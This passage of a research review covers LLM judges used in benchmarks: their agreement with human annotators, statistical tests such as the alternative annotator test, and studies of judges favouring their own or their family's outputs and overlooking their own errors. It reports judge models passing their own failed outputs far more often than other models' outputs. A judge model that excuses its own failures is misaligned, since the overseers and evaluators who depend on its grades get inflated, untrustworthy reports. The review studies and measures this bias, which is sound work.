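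| Human pronouns | 95% (0.90) | 87.5% (0.75) | 87.5% (0.75) | 77.5% (0.56) |
| Replacing human relationships | 85% (0.63) | 77.5% (0.51) | 77.5% (0.53) | 77.5% (0.51) |
| Deference | 80% (0.57) | 75% (0.48) | 70% (0.42) | 75% (0.50) |
| Engagement hooks | 95% (0.90) | 77.5% (0.55) | 82.5% (0.66) | 57.5% (0.18) |
| Flattery | 90% (0.76) | 65% (0.33) | 70% (0.44) | 65% (0.38) |
| All | 86.7% (0.73) | 79.4% (0.59) | 82.2% (0.65) | 71.7% (0.44) |

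The annotators gave the same label to 156 of the 180 replies. Claude gave a different label to 20 of those, Gemini to 25 and GPT-5.4 to 39. Overall, Claude's agreement with the annotators was 4.4 points below their agreement with each other, with an interval from 10 points below to 1 point above. GPT-5.4's was 15 points below, with an interval of 8 to 22 points below, which excludes equal agreement. Part of GPT-5.4's gap may come from criteria that the researchers had fitted to Claude.

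All three judges had trouble identifying flattery. The two annotators agreed on 18 of the 20 replies. Claude contradicted them on five of those 18, and the other two judges contradicted them on six each. Huang and colleagues say the hardest judgement in their criteria to automate is whether praise goes beyond what the message warrants. That is plausible, because a judge can spot an invented childhood from the reply alone, but whether praise is excessive also depends on what the user has done to earn it.

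Twenty replies are too few for precise estimates, however. The 95% interval for the annotators' 90% agreement on flattery is 70% to 97%. Claude's 70% comes from 40 comparisons, two per reply, and its interval is about 50% to 90% after accounting for that pairing. The interval for the 20-point gap between Claude and the annotators runs from slightly below zero to 43 points. To narrow it to 10 points on either side, the researchers would have needed about 95 flattery replies, or 855 replies for a study of all nine requirements.

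All three judges labelled the same 20 replies, so their low scores are not three separate confirmations. On the benchmark's full set of replies, kappa for flattery was 0.68 to 0.82 between pairs of these judges, but only 0.33 to 0.44 between the judges and people. The judges may therefore apply a similar interpretation of "flattery" that the annotators do not share. The annotators also worked in one laboratory and may share an interpretation of their own.

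The published tables don't show whether the judges flagged too many replies or too few. This matters more than the percentage agreement for a benchmark that reports an average flattery rate of 54%. The true rate is lower if the judges labelled ordinary courtesy as flattery, and higher if they missed flattery that people noticed.

### When the judge finds fewer violations

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, does report the direction. Seven models wrote research proposals from briefs that contained hard constraints, such as a budget limit. In some conversations a simulated user kept asking for more novelty or another component, and the proposals drifted from the brief. People who didn't know which model had written a proposal labelled each constraint as satisfied, stretched or violated. A model judge labelled 486 of the same constraint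 checks, from 78 proposals.

| | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stretched or violated | 61 (12.6%) | 26 (5.3%) |
| Violated outright | 27 (5.6%) | 0 |

These totals show that the judge's sensitivity was at most 43%. Even if all 26 of its flags matched human flags, it would have missed 35 of the 61 problems that people found.

Kruthof also compared verdicts on whole proposals. People found a violation in 30 of 109. If an adherence score of 2 or less out of 4 counts as a violation, the judge caught five of the 30 (17% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged two of the other 79 (97% specificity). It agreed with people on 75% of the proposals, but kappa was only 0.19. Part of the failure comes from the threshold. A score of 3 stands for a stretched constraint, so the judge may have detected some of the 25 missed violations and scored them as minor.

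Kruthof calls the benchmark's adherence results conservative because people found more violations than the judge did. This is fair for the overall rates, but the judge also understated the effect that the experiment was designed to measure by more than half. On the 67 proposals available for this comparison, pressure from the user lowered adherence by 1.11 points when people scored it and by 0.42 when the judge did.

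The leniency depends on which language model is the judge. On the same proposals, GPT-5.4 scored adherence about half a point lower than Claude Opus 4.6. An informal check on Turkish texts produced a much wider spread. One person marked 9 texts as positive, while the counts from five machine labellers ranged from 0 to 78. At least 69 of the 78 positives contradict that person's labels. One person's labels can't establish which texts were truly positive, and an informal check can't show how well judges handle Turkish, but counts of 0 and 78 on the same texts can't both be close to the true number.

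### Physicians and reference answers

OpenAI's HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, compared its grader with physicians using macro F1, a measure that exposes a judge that rarely flags anything. Physicians labelled whether replies met criteria from a set of 34 that several physicians had backed, and OpenAI scored its grader, GPT-4.1, against those labels. For yes-or-no labels, the F1 score for violations equals positive agreement, and macro F1 is the average of positive and negative agreement. A judge that never flags a violation has a positive agreement of 0, so its macro F1 cannot exceed 0.5 even if 99% of its labels are correct. By this measure, Kruthof's judge would score 0.56 on whole proposals.

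GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71. OpenAI also scored individual physicians against their colleagues, and GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes. This is decent evidence that GPT-4.1 can substitute for an additional physician as a grader, leaving aside whether it favours OpenAI's own models. It is weaker evidence that any particular label is correct, because physicians disagreed with each other so often that a score of 0.71 was enough to beat most of their averages.

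*Judge's Verdict* tested far more judges, 54, on an easier kind of question. The judges and three trained annotators compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and scored each as wrong, partly right or right. To pass, a judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 did. The next step used kappa to compare each judge's agreement with the annotators to the annotators' agreement with each other, and 27 of the 36 passed. The other nine ranked answers much as people did but gave different scores, which can happen when a judge is consistently too strict.

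Of the 27 successful judges, 23 were "human-like", with kappas within one standard deviation of the human average, and four were "super-consistent", with kappas more than one standard deviation above it. The standard deviation comes from only three numbers, one for each pair of annotators, so the boundary between the groups is imprecise. The text gives 0.781 as the lowest kappa for a human-like judge, but the results table lists one at 0.765.

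The four super-consistent judges agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. *Judge's Verdict* suggests that these judges may be more reliable than a typical person, or that they may oversimplify. Agreement figures alone can't show which explanation is right. A judge that makes fewer random errors than the annotators will agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other, but so will a judge that relies on a crude cue that all the annotators also use.

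### What equal agreement proves

A judge may agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still not be as good as a person. The first EUDAIMONIA comparison is a convenient test of this, with 88.9% agreement between people and 86.7% between the judge and people.

Suppose each annotator labels a share p of texts correctly, is equally accurate on violations and clean texts, and makes errors independently of everyone else. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

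p² + (1 − p)² = 0.889

The solution is p = 0.94, so each annotator is right about 94% of the time. A judge with accuracy q agrees with one of these annotators on a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of texts. Setting this to 0.867 gives q = 0.92. Under these assumptions the argument works. The judge is slightly less accurate than a person. A judge with 88.9% agreement would be exactly as accurate as a person, and higher agreement would mean higher accuracy.

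The argument fails if annotators share errors. Suppose that both annotators misread the criterion in the same way on 10% of the texts, perhaps because they regard any praise for a beginner as ordinary politeness. They agree on those texts but are wrong about all of them. To reach 88.9% agreement overall, they must agree on 87.7% of the remaining texts, which implies that each is accurate on 93.4% of those and 84% of all texts. The meaning of the judge's score then depends on whether the judge makes the same error.

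| Annotators | Judge | Judge's agreement with people | Judge's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, 94% accurate | Independent errors | 86.7% | 92% |
| Shared misreading, 84% accurate | Has the same misreading | 86.7% | 81% |
| Shared misreading, 84% accurate | Makes no errors | 84.1% | 100% |

All three rows are consistent with the same 88.9% agreement between people. In the last two rows, the judge that is wrong about nearly one text in five has higher agreement than the judge that is never wrong, so an evaluator who chose between them by agreement would pick the worse one.

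Such shared departures occurred in the DICES dataset, where safety experts rejected the raters' majority label on about a third of conversations. A judge could learn the same departures from its training data, or an evaluator could introduce them by revising a criterion until the judge and a few colleagues agreed. To detect them, the evaluator would need labels from people outside the group or texts whose correct label is known in advance, because more labels from the same annotators would not reveal the problem.

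The calculation also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on violations and clean texts. Kruthof's judge was far from meeting this assumption, and a judge that never flags anything is right on every clean text and wrong on every violation.

GPT-5.4 contradicted the two annotators on eight of the 19 engagement-hook replies on which they agreed. Random slips are unlikely to explain that many disagreements, and the judge probably read the criterion differently. Only the person responsible for the criterion can decide which reading is intended, and the disputed replies are a good place to start.

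### The alternative annotator test

Two agreement figures side by side don't tell a researcher how large a shortfall is acceptable, or whether a small study could have detected it. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal rule for the decision. Their alt-test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 texts. It measures whether the judge represents the group about as well as the group's own members do. With yes-or-no labels it works like this:

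1. Leave out one annotator, A. For each text, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as A, and the share who gave the same label as the judge.
2. Calculate how often the judge's share is at least as high as A's, and how often A's is at least as high as the judge's. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the judge's result is significantly higher than A's result minus an allowance, called epsilon. If so, the judge wins against A.
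4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several related tests.
5. Accept the judge if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Epsilon reflects the lower cost of a model judge compared with a human annotator. Calderon and colleagues suggest setting it to 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

With three annotators, the judge and A tie on most texts, because their scores in step 1 can differ only if they give different labels while B and C agree with each other. Suppose that among 100 texts, B and C agree with the judge and not A on six, and with A and not the judge on nine. The judge then does at least as well as A on 91 texts, and A does at least as well as the judge on 94, so the judge is behind by 0.03. The standard error of this difference is 0.039. With an epsilon of 0.1, the test statistic is (0.03 − 0.10) /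 0.039 = −1.8, giving a p-value of 0.037. If the comparisons with B and C give the same result, the correction requires a p-value below 0.027, so the judge wins against none of the annotators. With an epsilon of 0.2, the statistic is −4.4 and the judge wins against all three.

With the same 400 labels, the judge therefore fails if the annotators are crowd workers and passes if they are experts. Calderon and colleagues defend the larger allowance because experts are expensive and hard to recruit. But researchers often hire experts because mistakes on the task are serious, which is a reason for a smaller allowance. Calderon and colleagues accept that any value of epsilon can be valid if the researcher justifies it, and they list how serious mistakes would be among the considerations. The choice can decide the result. In their experiments with four models on ten datasets, nearly every model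 passed when epsilon was above 0.3 and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05.

Rare violations are a more serious problem for checklist evaluation. Suppose three annotators agree perfectly on 100 texts, including five violations, and the judge flags nothing. The judge loses to each annotator on five texts and ties on 95, so it is behind by 0.05. With an epsilon of 0.1, the strictest recommended setting, the p-value is 0.012 for every annotator, so the judge wins against all three and passes despite missing every violation.

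The experiments included a similar case, in which experts rated the consistency of summaries from 1 to 5 and gave 89% of them a 5. Mistral-v3, a small open model, passed the test for consistency because it also gave mostly 5s, while the other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time and failed. Across the whole dataset, Mistral's ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues correctly point out that their measure captures agreement that a correlation misses, but a model that always answered 5 could achieve much of that agreement. They also offer a version of the test that reweights unbalanced labels, which evaluators should use when violations are rare.

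The experiments support testing each criterion separately. In one dataset, experts rated the emotional support that models gave to queer young people on ten questions. All six model judges passed on sensitivity, one or two passed on each of five other questions, and none passed on the remaining four. A pass for the whole checklist would have hidden these failures. When the judges received instructions without worked examples, none passed on two of the ten datasets, and almost all passed on four. Adding four labelled examples to the instructions helped nearly every judge.

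The alt-test doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal judge under their test always reproduces the annotators' majority vote. In the example with a shared misreading, this judge would repeat the misreading and get a perfect score, and a judge that made no errors would lose to the annotators on most of the texts they had misread. They therefore recommend using expert annotators wherever possible, which makes a shared misreading less likely but can't rule it out.

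### Testing a judge when annotators label different texts

Each annotator also has to label enough texts for a separate statistical test, and in many studies each one labels too few. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each compared ten pairs of texts, so the individual tests had too little power to be useful. The study relied instead on the advantage probability, the share of comparisons in which the judge did at least as well as the person left out. Ties count in the judge's favour, so a poor judge can still score highly. The advantage probability is 0.91 for the judge in the worked example and 0.95 for the judge that missed every violation.

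*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that needs several labels for each text, but the annotators can differ between texts. A program draws many bootstrap samples of texts, with three human labels per text. For each sample, it calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the human labels, then recalculates it with one label per text replaced by the judge's. The judge passes if alpha falls by less than a small margin in at least about 95% of the samples. By default the margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, so if the human labels have an alpha of 0.76, the mixed panel's alpha can fall to about 0.74.

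Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, a judge that never flags a violation fails this test. If three annotators agree on every text and find five violations in 100 texts, alpha is 1. Replacing one label per text with this judge's label lowers alpha to 0.48, and the margin is zero because the annotators never disagreed.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. The pass rate rose to 47% when each judge used its best of five prompting methods, though picking the best of several results tends to overstate how well a judge would do on new texts. Judges that would pass with 300 texts often passed with about 100. Results depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one dataset is weak evidence that a judge will pass on another.

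The test requires some agreement between human annotators, and Omar and colleagues recommend it only when alpha is at least 0.2. It compares the judge with a typical annotator from the whole pool, so a judge can pass while consistently disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators. When the labels include each annotator's group, the researchers suggest running the test separately within each group.

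## Tests of judges grading their own output

Evaluators often want to compare the same models they trust most as judges, so a judge may have to label its own replies. A judge shows self-preference if it excuses failures in its own texts, or its model family's, more often than in other models' texts. Self-preference can change a ranking while barely affecting the judge's overall agreement with people, because the judge's own texts are usually a small part of the data.

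### Why self-preference needs a reference label

Suppose a judge checks 1,000 of its own replies and 1,000 of another model's for flattery, and flags 100 of its own and 200 of the other model's. If those are exactly the replies that flatter, the judge is perfectly accurate and its own model flatters less. If each model flattered 200 times and every flag is correct, the judge missed half of its own violations and none of the other model's. The flags are the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs reference labels for both sets of replies to know which case holds.

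*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) shows that how often a model ranks its own output above others' can be a misleading measure of bias. Eight models ranked medical conversations, including their own. As the conversations by Anthropic's Opus improved, the share of competing conversations it ranked below its own rose from 51.6% to 88.4%, yet it scored its own work more harshly than outside judges did. For another model the share fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, although it still ranked its own conversations higher than outside judges did.

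### From self-recognition to harmful preference

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models prefer their own texts because they recognise them. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then compared its own summaries with those of another model or a person, without being told who wrote them. It had to choose the better summary in one test and identify its own in another.

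GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after fine-tuning on 500 articles. Fine-tuned models that recognized their own summaries better also preferred them more strongly, and the relationship was roughly linear. When the researchers added authorship labels to the XSUM summaries and then swapped them, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled as their own. Swapping the labels had no clear effect on the other dataset or on Llama 2.

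Panickssery and colleagues accept that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes preference. Models they fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, followed the same trend, so fine-tuning in general may change both scores together.

The study also had no reference label for which summary was better, though one result partly makes up for this. When two models each judged their own summaries against the other's, their scores for their own work added up to more than 1. If one model prefers its own summaries 70% of the time and the other prefers its own 60% of the time, at least one of them is choosing its own too often, but the totals don't show which.

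In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks so that they could check which answers were correct. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Self-preference is deserved when the judge's answer is right and the other model's is wrong, and harmful when the judge's answer is wrong and the other model's is right.

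For example, suppose exactly one answer is right in each of 200 pairs, and the judge's own answer is right in 150. The judge chooses its own answer in 145 of those 150 pairs and in 30 of the other 50. Of these 175 choices, 145 (83%) are correct. The harmful self-preference propensity, the share of the judge's wrong answers that it still prefers, is 30/50, or 60%.

The largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, was extreme on both measures on the maths problems. About 97% of the choices it made in its own favour were deserved, but when its answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that models that solved problems better were generally better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90, but on the maths and multiple-choice questions they also preferred their own wrong answers more often.

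Repeated mistakes could explain a figure of 86% more simply than strong favouritism. A model that makes an algebra mistake when solving a problem may make the same mistake when checking the answers, and will then prefer a wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In the paper's rerun of the maths experiment, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54% and other models' wrong answers 34%. Only the 20-point difference is specific to its own answers, and it comes from just 20 problems.

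Roytburg and colleagues found that only 10.4% of the self-preference they measured over 37,448 comparisons exceeded this control. When they reran the 2024 summary experiment, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so that reversal depends on GPT-5's judgment. Some self-preference remained after the control even on checkable questions. Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points on the multiple-choice test.

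### A ratio for yes-or-no criteria

A checklist judge sees one text at a time and has no rival text to vote against, so it might be less prone to self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families. Every model was both a generator and a judge. The criteria came from two benchmarks on which a program can supply the reference label:

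- IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas".
- LiveCodeBench has programming problems with hidden tests. The study used 177 problems and 5,685 tests, and turned each test into a criterion. The judge had to work out whether a program would pass.

The criteria describe merits, so a failed criterion is a violation. The study's "overestimation rate" is the share of failed criteria that the judge marks as met. This is the share of violations it misses, or 1 − sensitivity, calculated separately for each generator. The measure of self-preference is then:

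ratio = (1 − sensitivity on the judge's own outputs) / (average of 1 − sensitivity on unrelated models' outputs)

Qwen 3 235B's outputs failed 65 IFEval instructions. As judge, Qwen wrongly passed 52 of these failures (80.0%), which is 1.30 times its average rate of 61.7% for models outside its family. Its sensitivity was poor in both cases, at 20% on its own outputs and 38% on those of unrelated models.

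| Judge and benchmark | Own failures missed | Unrelated models' failures missed | Ratio (95% interval) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, IFEval | 141 of 143 (98.6%) | 95.8% | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) | 89% |
| Qwen 3 235B, IFEval | 52 of 65 (80.0%) | 61.7% | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, IFEval | 23 of 64 (35.9%) | 36.6% | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 84% |
| GPT-5, IFEval | 7 of 32 (21.9%) | 14.9% | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 91% |
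| Claude Sonnet 4.5, LiveCodeBench | 253 of 853 (29.7%) | 16.6% | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 95% |
| GPT-oss-120B, LiveCodeBench | 115 of 578 (19.9%) | 3.3% | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 91% |
| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 128 of 337 (38.0%) | 1.9% | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 97% |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only Qwen 3 235B's and Gemma 3 27B's were significant. Gemma's was 1.08 (1.02–1.14). Failures were too rare for precise estimates. For example, if GPT-5 had missed one more of its 32 failures, its ratio would have risen from 1.47 to 1.68.

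A judge can have a ratio near 1 and still be poor. Gemma 3 4B missed almost every failure, whichever model wrote the output. It missed 95.8% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04. Its accuracy was still 89%, no better than that of a judge that passed every output.

On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 ratios were significantly above 1.

The nine open-weight judges showed much stronger self-preference on IFEval when they compared two outputs than when they answered yes or no. Asking about one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than asking about all of them together.

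### How a ratio of 20 fits with 97% accuracy

GPT-5 judged roughly 70,000 criteria on LiveCodeBench and missed 128 failures in its own programs. These misses are about 0.2% of the criteria, so they barely affect its overall accuracy. The ratio of its miss rate on its own failures to its miss rate on unrelated models' failures is large mainly because the second rate is only about 2%.

GPT-5's programs failed 5.9% of the tests, but as a judge GPT-5 missed 128 of those failures, which lowers its violation rate to 3.7% if false alarms are ignored. The unrelated models failed about 31% on average, and GPT-5's misses lower that by only 0.4 points. A shift of two points would not change GPT-5's position against models that fail 15% or 30% of the tests, but it could against a close rival. For example, a model that failed 5% would be better than GPT-5 but look worse.

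Stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped outputs by how accurately all 12 judges had labelled them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the groups and zero in the easiest. They also compared GPT-5 with one model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.45 (3.07–12.80) against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.33 (6.45–39.00) against Qwen 3 235B. Difficulty therefore seems to explain only part of the ratio of 20.

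These checks don't distinguish favouritism from a shared misunderstanding. If GPT-5 misreads a problem, its program will follow the misreading, and its verdict may too. Another model's program can fail the same test because of an obvious bug. Roytburg's control, which matches wrong answers across models, would help if the programs contained the same mistake.

The intervals are probably too narrow as well, because the bootstrap resampled individual criteria although many tests check the same program.

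LiveCodeBench also tests how well judges read code, not prose. Its results are good evidence that a strong judge can often miss faults in its own work, but they don't imply that GPT-5 would miss 38% of the flattery in its own writing. IFEval is closer to ordinary text, but GPT-5's interval there includes both no self-preference and a ratio of 2.5.

### Recognition, familiarity and length

Pombal and colleagues also asked the open-weight judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 (1.75–2.02) when judges recognised their own outputs and 0.72 (0.67–0.78) when they did not. On IFEval, the ratios were 1.16 and 1.09, with overlapping intervals. The LiveCodeBench gap fits the earlier findings on self-recognition, but it may partly reflect differences between judges, because the calculation pools nine of them and some models claim authorship much more readily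 than others, as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did in the 2024 study.

A judge could also favour familiar wording without recognising its author. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) used pairwise comparisons and found that judges from all four model families it tested favoured their own family's outputs. It linked much of this effect to the probability the judge assigned to the text. In the checklist study, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was still 1.48 (1.10–2.61) among the most predictable quarter of outputs, so familiarity is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

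Length made a bigger difference. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. Longer programs are harder to check, and a judge that can't trace a program may rely on the assumptions it made when writing it.

### Medical replies and a vote as the reference

No program can check most of HealthBench's criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five models, one from each family, as the reference. They calculated how far each judge's score for a generator differed from the vote's score, then subtracted that judge's average difference over all generators to remove its general leniency. A result of +5 means the judge gave the generator five more points out of 100 than expected from the judge's usual leniency.

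Of the 12 judges, six raised their own scores significantly, four lowered them, and two showed no clear effect. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points (4.1–5.2). Gemma 3 4B, the least accurate judge, was an outlier at 10.9. Either increase could change a close ranking.

Some of Gemma's bonus may come from how often it fails rather than from self-preference. If a judge misses half of all failures, whoever wrote the text, a model that fails 40% of its criteria gains 20 points, while one that fails 20% gains 10. Subtracting the judge's average leniency then leaves the weaker model with an apparent bonus. Gemma 3 4B was one of the weaker generators, and the unrelated judge Qwen 3 30B also gave it a bonus, of 4.9 points.

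The ratio of missed failures is less vulnerable to this problem. GPT-5 missed 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of those from unrelated models, a ratio of 1.54 (1.44–1.64). The ratio was 1.38 (1.29–1.49) when GPT-5 was compared with models of similar quality. Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 0.71 (0.69–0.73), so it missed its own failures less often than those from other models.

All these figures depend on the panel's vote. GPT-oss-120B was one of the five voters, which made its labels look more accurate than they would have against an independent reference. Its ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 (1.21–1.32) when the researchers removed its vote. The ratio for GPT-5 rose from 1.54 to 1.67 without the vote of a related model. The remaining voters can still be wrong, however. If GPT-5 correctly accepts a medical answer that most of the panel misunderstands, the calculation counts this as self-preference.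 Comparing the judges' labels with physicians' labels would be a better test.

Checklists of violations usually word their criteria as faults. In a regression on 400 HealthBench conversations, fault wording raised the odds of a miss by an extra 8% (1% to 16%) when judges graded their own replies. If a judge would otherwise miss 20% of its own violations, this raises the figure to about 21%. The effect is too small to justify rewriting a flattery criterion as a merit. Subject matter may have a larger effect. The odds of a miss roughly doubled for criteria on emergency referrals (1.2 to 3.9 times) and rose 6.5 times for those on communication, although that interval is wide (1.1 to 38).

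### Estimates from disagreement between judges

Many benchmarks have no independent labels and estimate self-preference by comparing judges' scores. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on scientists' requests, takes the gap between a judge's score for itself and its average score for other models, then subtracts the same gap calculated from the other judges' scores. If a judge scores itself 1.5 points above the other models and the gap in the other judges' scores is 0.7, its estimated self-preference is 0.8 points.

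GPT-5.6 Sol had an excess of 0.83, about twice the gap between first and second place, and was the only judge to rank itself first. Much of its advantage came from scoring Claude Opus 5 at 6.40, while the other two judges gave it 8.15 and 8.29. A judge can therefore raise its own rank by marking down a close competitor, and a check limited to its own outputs would not detect this.

*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, made a similar estimate from 7,489 yes-or-no labels of "Unacceptable". It used a regression that accounted for each judge's strictness and each generator's failure rate to test whether judges treated models from their own family differently. It found evidence of self-preference, but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. Huang and colleagues also estimated a same-family effect for EUDAIMONIA.

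Such estimates show that judges tend to rate their own family's output higher than other judges do, but they do not show which judge is right. A developer might train its generator and its judge to follow one interpretation of a rule, while other developers choose another. Each judge would then favour its own family even if it applied its interpretation perfectly.

### When a model reviews an answer it has just written

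In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models often graded an output more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. The outputs were identical in both cases, so a difference in quality could not explain the difference in grades. The effect was strongest for outputs the models had just written themselves. Simply telling a model that it had written an output had little effect.

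In one experiment, tests could determine whether the code was correct. Grades given in a new conversation separated correct from incorrect code with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the code was in an earlier turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and graded the code in a single reply. The grades from the new conversation were therefore more accurate as well as stricter.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models missed errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when a user presented them. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an average "blind spot" of 64.5% across 14 open models from this line of work. When models were made to continue with a word such as "But" or "However", they corrected some of the errors they had missed. This suggests that the models could find the errors but had seldom seen examples of self-correction in training.

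*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) is a partial counterexample to the idea that models are lenient towards their own answers. Models accepted about as many answers when they judged each one immediately after writing it as when they acted as outside judges and could see the reasoning. Visible reasoning misled them in both roles. Some apparent leniency towards a model's own answer may therefore come from the judge seeing a persuasive argument for it.

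A checklist evaluation can avoid much of this by sending each reply to the judge in a new conversation, without the generator's private reasoning. A chatbot that checks its own draft before sending it lacks these safeguards, so tests of the same model as a separate judge may overstate how many violations the chatbot will catch.

### Remedies

**Judges from other families.** Using a judge unrelated to any of the generators removes self-preference by definition. A different model from the same family isn't a safe substitute. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 8.95 (7.76–10.29) for GPT-5's programs, higher than for its own. *K-Bench* recommends excluding contestants from the panel, or adding enough neutral judges that the contestants can't form a majority.

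Excluding the models being ranked from judging can also rule out the best judge. GPT-5 missed 1.9% of unrelated models' failures on LiveCodeBench, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 16.6%. An evaluator could let Claude judge GPT-5's programs and GPT-5 judge the rest, but GPT-5 would then have a more lenient judge than its competitors. Using one neutral judge for every generator makes a ranking fairer, even if that judge is less accurate. Its error rates may still differ between generators, which complicates any later correction of the scores.

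A majority vote by a panel of five judges, one from each family, reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.15 to 4.18 (3.64–4.69) and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, none of the five changes was significant. GPT-5 had only one vote, so at least two judges from other families must have passed each failure that the panel missed. The ratio of 4.18 is therefore further evidence that GPT-5's mistakes were hard to spot.

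Panels of judges work poorly when their members make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that increasing a panel of identical small Qwen judges from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing model families did not make errors independent either. Pombal and colleagues also found shared errors on criteria that every generator had failed. The correct label was always "fail", but the judges agreed more than chance would predict about which failures to pass, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench.

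The same study attributes most of a panel's benefit to its accurate members. The supporting regression doesn't show this, because it predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the panel's own ratio. In that regression, higher accuracy is also associated with more self-preference.

Removing criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference on IFEval, but it narrows what the evaluation measures, and the hardest principles are likely to be dropped first. The filter might also keep a criterion that all the judges misread, as may have happened with flattery in the EUDAIMONIA study. Disagreement is more useful for choosing which criteria people should check than for choosing which to drop.

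Chen and colleagues found that judges preferred their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before deciding, and that models trained for long reasoning preferred them least often. Using the control for equally wrong answers, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit from reasoning, and some Qwen models favored their own answers more. Khullar and colleagues also found no consistent improvement from a larger reasoning budget.

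On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 with low reasoning effort, 1.48 with medium and 1.60 with high, and the intervals overlapped widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% with high effort, while its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.63. The ratio can rise even when a judge misses fewer of its own failures. For example, if reasoning cut a judge's misses from 40% to 20% on its own texts and from 40% to 12% on other models' texts, its ratio would rise from 1.0 to 1.7. Evaluators who test a remedy therefore need to report both miss rates as well as the ratio.

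## Experiments that change the question put to the judge

The same judge can label the same text differently if the evaluator rewords the criterion, presents it alongside other criteria, or offers a different set of answers. Experiments that vary only the request measure how much these choices affect the violation rate.

### One rule or fifty-seven

In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 500 exchanges between a user and a chatbot, and 57 short rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec. The rules range from "Do not encourage self-harm" to "Be warm". In one procedure, the judge saw a single rule and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether the reply violated it. In the other, it saw all 57 rules and gave a verdict on each, then an overall verdict. The researchers repeated every request five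 times because the judges' answers vary from run to run.

Depending on the judge, 37 to 45 of the 57 rules (65% to 79%) had significantly different violation rates in the two procedures. In nearly all of these cases, the judge found fewer violations with the full set, though for a few rules at least one judge found more. Many of the largest drops were for rules about style, such as "Be concise and conversational" and "Be creative". But all six judges also found fewer violations of a rule that Liao and colleagues consider critical to safety, which forbids a model from pursuing objectives other than those it was given.

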